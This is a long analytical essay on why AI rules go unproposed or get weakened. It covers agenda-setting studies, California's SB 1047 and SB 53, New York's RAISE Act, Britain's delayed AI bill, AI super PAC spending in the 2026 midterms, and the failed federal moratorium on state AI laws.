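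It is harder to tell whether a committee is a form of placation. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI, and that 18 of these states had published reports. The reports emphasised AI's benefits and treated its risks briefly and vaguely, which would suit anyone who hoped to avoid rules. But Migineishvili and colleagues also cite a finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Perhaps states with a strong interest in AI tend both to set up committees and to pass laws. Even so, the finding counts against the idea that the committees generally exist to keep the issue from being addressed.

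When agenda denial keeps a public body from taking up a grievance, the result is a nondecision in the 1963 sense. But an official's response to a grievance doesn't prove agenda denial by itself, because an official who disputes a critic's facts may be right.

### What American officials talked about

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded 63 US federal AI strategy documents, about 2,300 pages, that the government published between 2016 and 2020 and itself selected as important. He recorded the events and indicators that officials cited to show that AI needed attention, and classed each as traditional (mainly economic, military or technical) or transformative (scandals, disasters, protests, poverty and unfairness). Nearly 96% of the events and 84% of the indicators were traditional. Only 10 documents mentioned any transformative events, although wrongful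 arrests and biased facial recognition were already in the news.

Officials discussed ethics in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59. But they often named an ethical concern without proposing a specific solution, or justified the solution by its benefit to industry. They wanted trustworthy AI, for example, partly so that more consumers would adopt it. Schiff tentatively offers mostly innocent explanations: engineers can offer technical fixes for privacy but not for inequality, proposals to reduce inequality clash with values common in American politics, and each agency interprets a new question through its usual methods. He coded the documents alone, and they contain little about lobbying or private meetings, so the study can't identify who narrowed the agenda, though it does establish that the agenda was narrow.

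Public concern might have widened the list of AI problems. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 messages from members of Congress. A one-standard-deviation rise in the public's weekly messages was associated with a 22.4% rise in Congress's messages over their average. The figure was 20.2% for messages about innovation, 13.1% for ethics and 3.7% for international competition, but the last two were not statistically significant.

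The ethics result does not show that Congress ignored the public. Members sent only about two messages a week on AI ethics, so a real effect of 13% would be hard to detect. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half of them in three years, while its share of the public's messages rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members evidently took up ethics for some reason other than pressure on Twitter. Schiff also warns that outside events could have influenced both groups at once.

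Both datasets end before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which brought AI to the attention of far more politicians. Leach examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most participants represented the technology industry, and they used their accounts of AI's future to argue for particular forms of governance while presenting others as infeasible or even anti-American. But a background in the industry doesn't determine what a witness will say. Former insiders testified at the last hearing, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and criticised its approach to safety.

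For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about industry influence in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, ahead of direct advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9). Wei and colleagues define agenda-setting as stressing or playing down certain views, setting priorities in policy discussions, or framing problems in ways that favour industry. This definition is broad enough to cover much of what any company says to a legislator. The count also measures how many experts mentioned agenda-setting, rather than how often it changed a policy, and the sample did not include people speaking for industry.

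State legislators had more freedom at first, because nobody had yet settled what kind of issue AI was. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied the passage of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Advocates could attach a proposal to whichever policy field offered the least resistance, such as insurance rather than policing, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. This freedom shrank as lobbyists coordinated better and AI became tied to issues already associated with one party. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, so the case studies deserve more weight than the survey percentages.

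### Three governments, three problems

Governments that regulate the same technology can leave out different things. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) compared policy documents from 2020 to early 2025 on public-sector use of algorithms to make or inform decisions.

| Jurisdiction | The problem, as officials framed it | What the framing left out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An "innovation gap": burdensome rules hold the technology back | A right to have an automated decision explained, and diffuse harms outside existing law |
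| European Union | A "trust deficit": people need legal safeguards before they will accept AI | Whether an explanation helps a person who has little power to contest the decision |
| China | A "stability risk": algorithms on private platforms may unsettle society | The state's own use of AI for surveillance and policing |

Mark and Morison chose the documents for their prominence, and a different selection might shift the emphasis. Their comparison still shows that a government can regulate actively while staying silent on a particular harm. China, for instance, gave people a right to refuse certain automated decisions, but with broad exemptions for state agencies.

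Framing explains less about what happened after 2024, when, Mark and Morison argue, all three governments softened their approach. The United States revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, and the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive days after the announcement of a €200 billion investment fund. If officials with three different ideas of the problem moved in the same direction, a shared pressure, such as the wish to attract investment, probably influenced them more than framing did.

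### Safety as an argument against rules

Companies can also support safety in a way that weakens the case for binding rules. Yew and Judge's main example is evaluations, the tests developers use to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability. Developers promise to adopt certain safeguards if a test reveals one, and they present the tests as rigorous enough for that purpose. But in debates about legislation, they stress that the science is immature. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same reason in 2024 for not legislating "too prescriptively, too early". He was responding to SB 1047, a California bill on advanced models that the governor later vetoed.

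These positions can be consistent, because a company can revise its own policy within weeks if a test proves unreliable, while a premature statute is hard to correct. But this supports a flexible rule much more than it supports having no rule. For example, a legislature could require developers to publish their tests and let an agency update the methods.

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts the government's cooperative testing agreements with the campaign by much of the industry against SB 1047, which the institute describes as a bill for baseline documentation and review. That description omits the bill's more demanding parts, such as a duty to be able to shut a model down, so opposing the bill does not prove that the companies were only pretending to support safety. Yew and Judge accept that the techniques may work as intended, and do not allege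 pretence either. They argue that people who judge a technique only by its stated purpose will overlook its effect on regulation.

### The race with China

In February 2025 the US vice president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. A month later OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both as examples of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that the belief assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows development substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

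He rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and research on environmental regulation has generally found only small effects on competitiveness. A country that dismantles its safeguards also makes it easier for hostile groups to use its AI for propaganda or biological weapons. A race to build systems as capable as humans could produce ones that nobody controls.

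A careful defender of the race argument can accept much of this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would soon speed up AI research itself, so a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive military advantage. A country would also need a comfortable lead to slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment. If he is right, a narrow gap is a reason to hurry, and the way rivals caught up in the past is a poor guide to the future. And if a catastrophe could begin in any country, rules adopted by only one would set that country back and might still not prevent the catastrophe.

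Benchmark scores from 2025 cannot refute this defence. At the end of 2026, the best downloadable Chinese models are still some months behind the leading American systems, so the lead has been short but has not disappeared. But politicians and companies have used the defence to justify much more silence than it supports. It applies only to rules that would delay the most advanced systems long enough to change who is ahead. If the lead is six months, a three-week outside check on internal systems would not erase it, and a rule on hiring software would hardly affect it. The defence also assumes that someone will use the lead to work on safety when the time comes, but without a rule, that choice belongs to a company with strong reasons to keep developing its systems instead.

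China also regulates AI. Mark and Morison describe its mandatory security assessments for public generative AI tools and its 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content. These measures mostly protect the state's control over information, and they may slow developers less than a strict safety rule would. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that any regulation means defeat.

Officials can sincerely believe an argument that happens to suit industry. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine (2026) traces the American idea of an AI race with China to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. China published a national AI plan the following year. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the AlphaGo victories China's "Sputnik moment", and Americans interpreted the plan through their memories of the Cold War, although it never mentioned the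 United States. Washington then adopted policies to contain Chinese AI, which Boine thinks probably encouraged China to race.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a press account of background conversations with President Biden's senior officials. According to the account, whatever they said publicly about ethics and job losses, they privately put keeping ahead of China above everything else. This suggests that they believed in that priority, since people use a pretext mainly with outsiders. Inaction based on that belief would be ideological in McConnell and ’t Hart's scheme. Companies may still have helped spread the belief, but showing that would require evidence of who persuaded whom, and when.

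National security can also become a reason for oversight. In June 2025, as the US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Less than a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration was assigning AI reviews to the same body, and the National Security Agency was using a new model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

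### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Some critics think that warnings about human extinction distract from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes, and that this benefits AI companies. Crenson's evidence that local issues displace one another makes the idea plausible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) agrees that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction is the cause. The success of ChatGPT may have caused both the surge of investment in AI and the increased fear of it.

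*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. They then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are or how great their impact would be.

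The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.18 points. The exception was the second study, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The third study, which had more participants, found no such fall.

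This is good evidence against the idea that people who read about extinction stop worrying about bias. But a participant can rate both risks highly, while a legislative committee that spends a morning on one has less time for the other. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas lobbyists and advisers may repeat a message to lawmakers for years. Nor do lawmakers respond equally to everyone. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that politically engaged partisans have a stronger influence on state legislators' agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments do not settle how narratives affect funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

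Other people worry that attention to present harms will push catastrophic risk aside, and some critics openly want that to happen. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the British House of Lords has said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. These statements show what the critics wanted, but not whether they succeeded. The EU AI Act has separate duties for models with systemic risks and for sensitive uses such as welfare decisions, so lawmakers can evidently deal with both in one statute.

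The federal documents Schiff studied suggest that economic priorities overshadowed both kinds of risk. Between 2016 and 2020, officials wrote mostly about the economy, the workforce and the race for innovation. They hardly mentioned wrongful arrests or the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk about advanced AI.

An experiment on legislators is a more direct test of framing than one on the public. In late 2021, two researchers and a think tank emailed about 7,300 American state legislators, varying the message at random. A story, such as one about Robert Williams's wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, raised engagement by 30% compared with basic information about the think tank (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Expert facts worked about equally well. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economics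 and geopolitics, among both Republicans and Democrats. A general lack of interest is therefore a poor explanation for the absence of rules on ethical harms.

Engagement here meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, and no legislator had to give up one issue to pursue another. To test for displacement, researchers could randomly assign offices to receive material on catastrophic risk, material on present harms, or nothing, and then count the bills and hearing requests each group produced over the next session. If the offices that received material on catastrophic risk proposed fewer bills on present harms than those that received nothing, the critics would have evidence of displacement, which they now lack.

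## Rules that are not proposed because opposition is expected

Legislators who take an AI harm seriously may still decline to propose a rule because they expect somebody powerful to punish them for it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich named this pattern the rule of anticipated reactions in the 1930s. His example was the British Foreign Office, where a senior official, Eyre Crowe, had said that public opinion forced a change of policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich replied that officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react, and chose policies to avoid such reversals. Public opinion therefore influenced many policies without forcing officials to change them afterward.

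A legislator considering an AI rule, such as compulsory outside inspection of AI systems, may forecast how a developer would respond, how likely that response is and what consequences it would have. If the consequences look too serious, the legislator drops the idea or drafts something weaker. The developer then has nothing to oppose, so no letter, vote or amendment records a conflict.

Suppose the legislator values proposing the inspection duty at *V* and believes that retaliation has probability *q* and would cause a loss of *L*. The legislator proposes the duty only if *V* is greater than *qL*. With *V* = 10, *q* = 0.3 and *L* = 40, the expected loss is 12, so the duty is never proposed. A reporting duty might be worth only 6, but if it lowers *q* to 0.05, the expected loss falls to 2 and the legislator proposes that instead. These numbers are invented, but in any such case the decision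 depends only on the legislator's estimates. A company's reputation can therefore be enough to prevent a proposal, as U.S. Steel's was in Gary. A company that spends money to defeat a legislator has failed to deter that legislator, but the spending may raise everyone else's estimate of *q*.

Bachrach and Baratz argued that a threat works only if the people threatened know what is expected of them, regard the sanction as a loss and believe the threat is serious. A president's threat to campaign against a member of Congress is useless, for instance, if the member thinks the president's opposition will win them votes. They also described "misanticipated reactions", in which someone grudgingly conforms and later learns that the other party never meant to punish anyone. A company that gets everything it asks for may have little power if it asks only for what legislators would accept anyway.

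Friedrich suggested looking for reversals. If a group has once made officials reverse a decision, it probably also influences decisions that never have to be reversed. This is a sensible way to choose where to look, but one reversal can't establish why officials later proposed no rule.

### Why governments worry about business confidence

A legislator may fear that proposing an AI rule will drive away companies or investors, or lead a well-funded group to buy attack advertising. Governments also depend on developers for expertise and access. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested new models largely under voluntary arrangements, which a company could decline to renew.

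The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why such fears carry so much weight. Market economies leave decisions about investment, jobs and production to private firms. Voters blame the government when those decisions turn out badly, but the government cannot order firms to invest. It has to offer inducements, so officials pay attention to what business needs even when no one lobbies them. In a 1982 article, Lindblom added that the punishment for ignoring those needs is automatic. If a new rule lowers expected profits, managers cut investment for ordinary commercial reasons and unemployment rises, even though nobody intended to punish the government.

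Financial markets can react before a legislature passes anything. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the November 2026 midterm elections to the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress. Investors also worried about how companies would finance data centres and whether AI spending would pay off, so the election explains only part of the fall. But a politician who saw this could reasonably conclude, without hearing from any company, that strict AI rules would be expensive.

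Lindblom's theory does not easily explain why business so often loses. David Vogel, another political scientist, pointed out that Congress passed major environmental and consumer laws around 1970 over industry's objections, although the economy then also depended on private investment. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2002 that this dependence matters most where firms can easily leave, which makes an American state more vulnerable than a national government.

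California may be less vulnerable to threats of relocation than it seems. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, the state's bill on advanced AI models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so moving would not exempt them. That removes one reason to leave, but a state can still lose jobs because a company is annoyed or because legislators elsewhere offer it a tax break.

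### California's SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to DLA Piper's *California’s SB-1047* (2024), the bill required developers to make safety determinations before training an advanced model, meet a list of safety requirements and report incidents to a new state office. The table compares an early text of the bill, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the text after its main amendments in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, listed those amendments and the reasons for them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

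| Subject | 8 April 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Developer's statement of compliance | Sent to the Division, under penalty of perjury | Sent to the attorney general, with no new criminal liability |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Civil penalties | For violations of the bill's duties | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
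| Safety tests | Developer specifies them before training | Developer records them before release |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Compulsory, with binding rules for auditors |
| Publication | Safety protocol goes to the Division | Developer publishes its protocol and audit reports, with redactions |

Some changes strengthened the bill. An analysis for the California Assembly describes committee amendments that removed an exemption and required outside audits from 2028; legislators later moved that date up to 2026. The August amendments abolished the new Division but also gave the public access to documents that only officials would have seen. Other changes narrowed the bill in stages. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that amendments in June had already focused it on very large models and addressed objections to the shutdown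 requirements from open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify.

Developers publicly asked for many of these changes. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta wrote to legislators that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe" and that it relied on standards that did not exist. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* attributes several of the August changes to recommendations by Anthropic. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes a statement by Wiener that the amendments had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders". Calvin wrote that the Division was dropped because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead".

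Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and Foley & Lardner (2024) note his concern about which models it covered. Dahl's method is adequate for analyzing this whole sequence, in which the companies won some amendments and the governor decided the outcome. The August changes involved some anticipation, because a sponsor who softens a bill to avoid a veto is predicting what the governor will do. The governor may in turn be predicting what companies will do. But the demands behind the changes were on record before Wiener accepted them.

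Wiener's next bill, SB 53, is a better place to look for proposals withheld because opposition was expected. It became law in September 2025 and mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It never included SB 1047's duties to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Perhaps Wiener left them out to avoid a second veto. But Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after the first veto, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency and outside verification. A legislator who found the report convincing might have written much the same bill.

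SB 53 also helps to explain why state law lacks independent verification, because California legislators considered a version of it and took it out. The July 2025 text required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators deleted the requirement in September before they passed the bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act went through a similar process. The bill that Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025 required a yearly outside audit of each large developer and protected employees who reported dangers. The legislature passed the bill in June without either provision. That version still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

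Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it along the lines of SB 53. The revision removed the prohibition on release and reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also added an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, which SB 53 does not have. New York governors often bargain over bills before signing them, and both sides knew what they were giving up. Like the veto of SB 1047, this was an open exercise of a governor's power, whatever part companies played in persuading Hochul.

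The deletions between March and June are harder to interpret. New York already had a general law protecting whistleblowers, which may be why the employee provisions were dropped. The sponsors may have removed the audits because companies objected, because they expected companies to object, or because few auditors knew how to examine an advanced model. Comparing the texts can show when the provisions were removed but not why. To learn why, a researcher would need the sponsors' drafts and correspondence, especially any that show whether the first complaint about audits came before or after the sponsors decided to remove them.

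Kwon and Casper's suggestion that legislators inherited a blind spot from product law is thus weaker for verification than for other aspects of internal deployment. Both legislatures had a proposal for outside audits before them. The audits would have checked whether a developer complied with the law and its own safety rules, but would not necessarily have tested every system it used internally. Still, the idea of outside checks on a developer's conduct reached legislators who could adopt it, so its removal was not a nondecision in the 1963 sense.

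### Britain's postponed bill

The British government postponed an AI bill before publishing any text for companies to oppose. The Labour Party's manifesto of June 2024 promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won the election, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" when it set out its plans in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation within the next year would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

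The *Guardian* reported the first clear postponement in February 2025. Ministers had hoped to publish a short bill before Christmas and now did not expect one before the summer. According to the newspaper's sources in the Labour Party, ministers wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the *Guardian* reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year because Kyle wanted a more comprehensive one that also covered copyright, over which ministers had been fighting the House of Lords for months.

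The February report closely matches Friedrich's description of anticipated reactions. In it, ministers held back because they expected a bad response from companies and Washington, and nobody had to carry out a threat. The evidence is still thin, since it consists of what unnamed people told a newspaper. The copyright dispute was also real, and a government may sincerely prefer one broad law to two narrow ones. But ministers could have passed a short bill on the most powerful models first and dealt with copyright later, as they had originally planned. The wish for a broader bill therefore explains the June change of plan better than it explains the earlier missed dates.

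Binding regulation had been a manifesto promise, so the issue was already public when the government postponed it. But officials may also have removed particular duties, such as an inspection duty, from internal drafts because they expected developers to object. In that case, people outside the government never learned that there was anything to argue about.

### The AI industry's election money

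American legislators have a further reason for caution. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the purpose of Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

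A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that by September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors on both sides had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. A legislator who proposes an AI rule can therefore expect some money in support as well as some against, so the industry's threat is less frightening than the total suggests.

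The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Sledge calculated that $21.3 million of this was spent for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York City. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future opposing Bores and about $15 million from Public First supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

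This is poor evidence that attack advertising works, although other politicians might take it as a warning. Bores's supporters outspent the opposing network by nearly two to one, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future removed an author of an AI law from the race but did not replace him with an opponent of such laws.

The AI committees themselves grew cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the committees had recognised how unpopular AI and its data centres had become. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, reports that by 26 October the network had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had reported $34 million in cash. If the observers are right, Leading the Future was also acting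 on anticipated reactions, in this case those of voters.

AI committees of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, by the count that Stan cites. The larger figure of $250 million in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than the AI industry did. The results were poor for both AI camps:

| Race | AI money | Result |
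|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th District (primary) | Over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores; about $15 million from Public First in support | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from committees linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham (Stan); White counts nearly $4.1 million | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; $612,000 against Buckhout from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Buckhout lost |
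| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |

Much of the rest went to candidates in safe seats. White describes cryptocurrency committees similarly giving modest sums to likely winners to reward loyalty and improve their success rates. These donations change few election results, but they may still buy goodwill from people who will sit in Congress.

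### Has anyone held back?

No legislator is publicly known to have dropped an AI proposal because of this money. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. That is plausible, and AI donors copied the cryptocurrency industry's methods, but White's evidence concerns election spending, not abandoned bills. Legislators also have little reason to admit that they dropped a proposal out of fear. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analyses 150 AI bills from the 118th Congress, but a collection of bills leaves out proposals that legislators decided not to introduce.

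New York's legislators removed the audits from the RAISE Act before Leading the Future existed, so the network cannot have prompted that change. California's legislators removed audits from SB 53 a few weeks after the network launched, and by then Meta had announced its own super PAC in the state. That timing is consistent with intimidation, but Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed the previous bill, which would have been reason enough to compromise.

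A better test would compare retiring legislators with colleagues who face a competitive election. If election money deters proposals, those facing a competitive election should have introduced fewer AI bills with demanding requirements after August 2025 than before, and retiring legislators should show a smaller change. Retiring legislators may lose interest in new projects for other reasons, so the comparison should also include their bills on subjects where no comparable political committee is active.

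### Threats that failed

Threats to leave a market have a mixed record. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and the EU later passed the law with duties for general-purpose models. In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a proposed law that would make it bargain with news publishers. Parliament passed the law the next month and Google stayed, although Facebook won some amendments by briefly blocking news on its service.

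Spending can also draw attention to a subject donors want to keep quiet. Bores said the money spent on the New York race "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the nickname "Data Center Darline" and won. This resembles Bachrach and Baratz's member of Congress who expects to gain votes from the president's hostility. By October, Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman had told staff he had no plans for a second $25 million gift, as Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

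Pressure has sometimes helped produce the law it was meant to prevent. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had written a book about dangerous cars. When the surveillance became public in 1966, the company's president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee, and the publicity helped Congress pass a federal car safety law that September.

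## Rules about who may decide

A legislator willing to fight a powerful industry must also belong to a body with the authority to adopt a rule. Congress can take that authority away from the states, and a conference that decides by consensus cannot use its authority while one government objects. In both cases, opponents can argue about federalism or the order of business without discussing the danger the rule addresses. Such procedures are part of what Schattschneider called the mobilization of bias, even if their designers were not thinking about AI.

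### Replacing state rules and removing them

Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides state or local law, does not always reduce regulation. Congress can set a minimum and let states demand more, as it does with wages. It can set a single standard that states may not exceed, as it did for nutrition labels in 1990. Or it can forbid state rules without adopting any of its own. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, Congress barred states from regulating airlines' fares and routes while it phased out federal control of both, because it had concluded that competition would work better than regulation.

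A ban on state rules with no replacement always leads to silence, while a single national standard does so only where it covers less than the state laws it displaces. Suppose a federal law required AI developers to report on safety and also blocked state rules on training data. It would replace one kind of duty and remove another, so calling the whole law either a national standard or a moratorium would be misleading.

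### The moratorium the Senate rejected

In May 2025, Republicans on a House committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Criminal laws would have stayed in force, as would general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The bill did not replace the blocked laws with federal rules.

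The sponsors put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which helped it through the House. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. House members had to accept or reject the whole package of about 1,000 pages, and they passed it by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have opposed the bill if she had. Even a member who had read the provision and disliked it could stop it only by voting against the president's tax cuts.

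Reconciliation bills may contain only provisions that affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Cruz then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a five-year version with exceptions for some laws, including those on children's online safety. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day or so, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

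The moratorium passed the House inside a package, but almost every senator voted to strike it when it stood alone. That is good evidence that the packaging mattered, but the margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz also voted to strike the provision, because nobody gained by defending it after the deal collapsed. By then 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected, so senators had also heard from people who had not spoken to the House before its vote. In the autumn, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, another package that members are reluctant to vote down, but gave up for lack of support.

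If the moratorium had become law, a single decision by Congress would have prevented many decisions by states. A resident who lost a job opportunity to faulty software could still have complained to a state legislator, but the legislator would have had little reason to hold a hearing on a bill the state could not enforce. The resident could have hoped for a new AI rule only from Congress, which had passed very few.

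### The executive order and Colorado's law

Trump tried to achieve by executive order part of what Congress had refused. A president cannot override state laws this way without Congress or an agency using powers Congress has given it, so the order of 11 December 2025 aimed to make AI laws more expensive for states to keep. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list state AI laws it considered onerous and withhold part of the money in a $42 billion broadband programme from states that had them. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. Trump also asked advisers to draft a federal law that would displace state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

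The legal threat was weaker than it sounded. One ground for suing was that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the law's costs fell on farmers in other states. Congress, more than the president, also decides the conditions on federal grants. Still, a state may give way to avoid a long lawsuit even if it expects to win.

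States reacted differently to the order. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later. In February 2026, Axios reported that the White House had written to a Utah legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that would have required developers to publish safety plans. The bill failed. The letter shows that the White House put pressure on the legislators who decided on the bill, but not that they would otherwise have passed it.

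The only state law that Trump's order cited as harmful was Colorado's, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Users also had to assess the system's effects, tell people about it and offer them an appeal. According to the order, the law might force AI models to produce false results, because it covered unequal effects on different groups as well as deliberate discrimination. A developer might then distort an accurate model to even out its results. But the law applied only to unequal effects that were unlawful. American employment law has restricted hiring tests with unequal effects since 1971, while letting employers keep a test that is relevant to the job.

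Colorado's duties never took effect in their original form. The law was due to start in February 2026, but legislators could not agree on amendments at a special session in August 2025 and postponed it to the end of June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado, arguing that the law violated freedom of speech, and the Justice Department joined the case. The next month the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one, which starts in January 2027. The new law keeps notices, explanations and human review for people who receive an adverse decision, but drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments.

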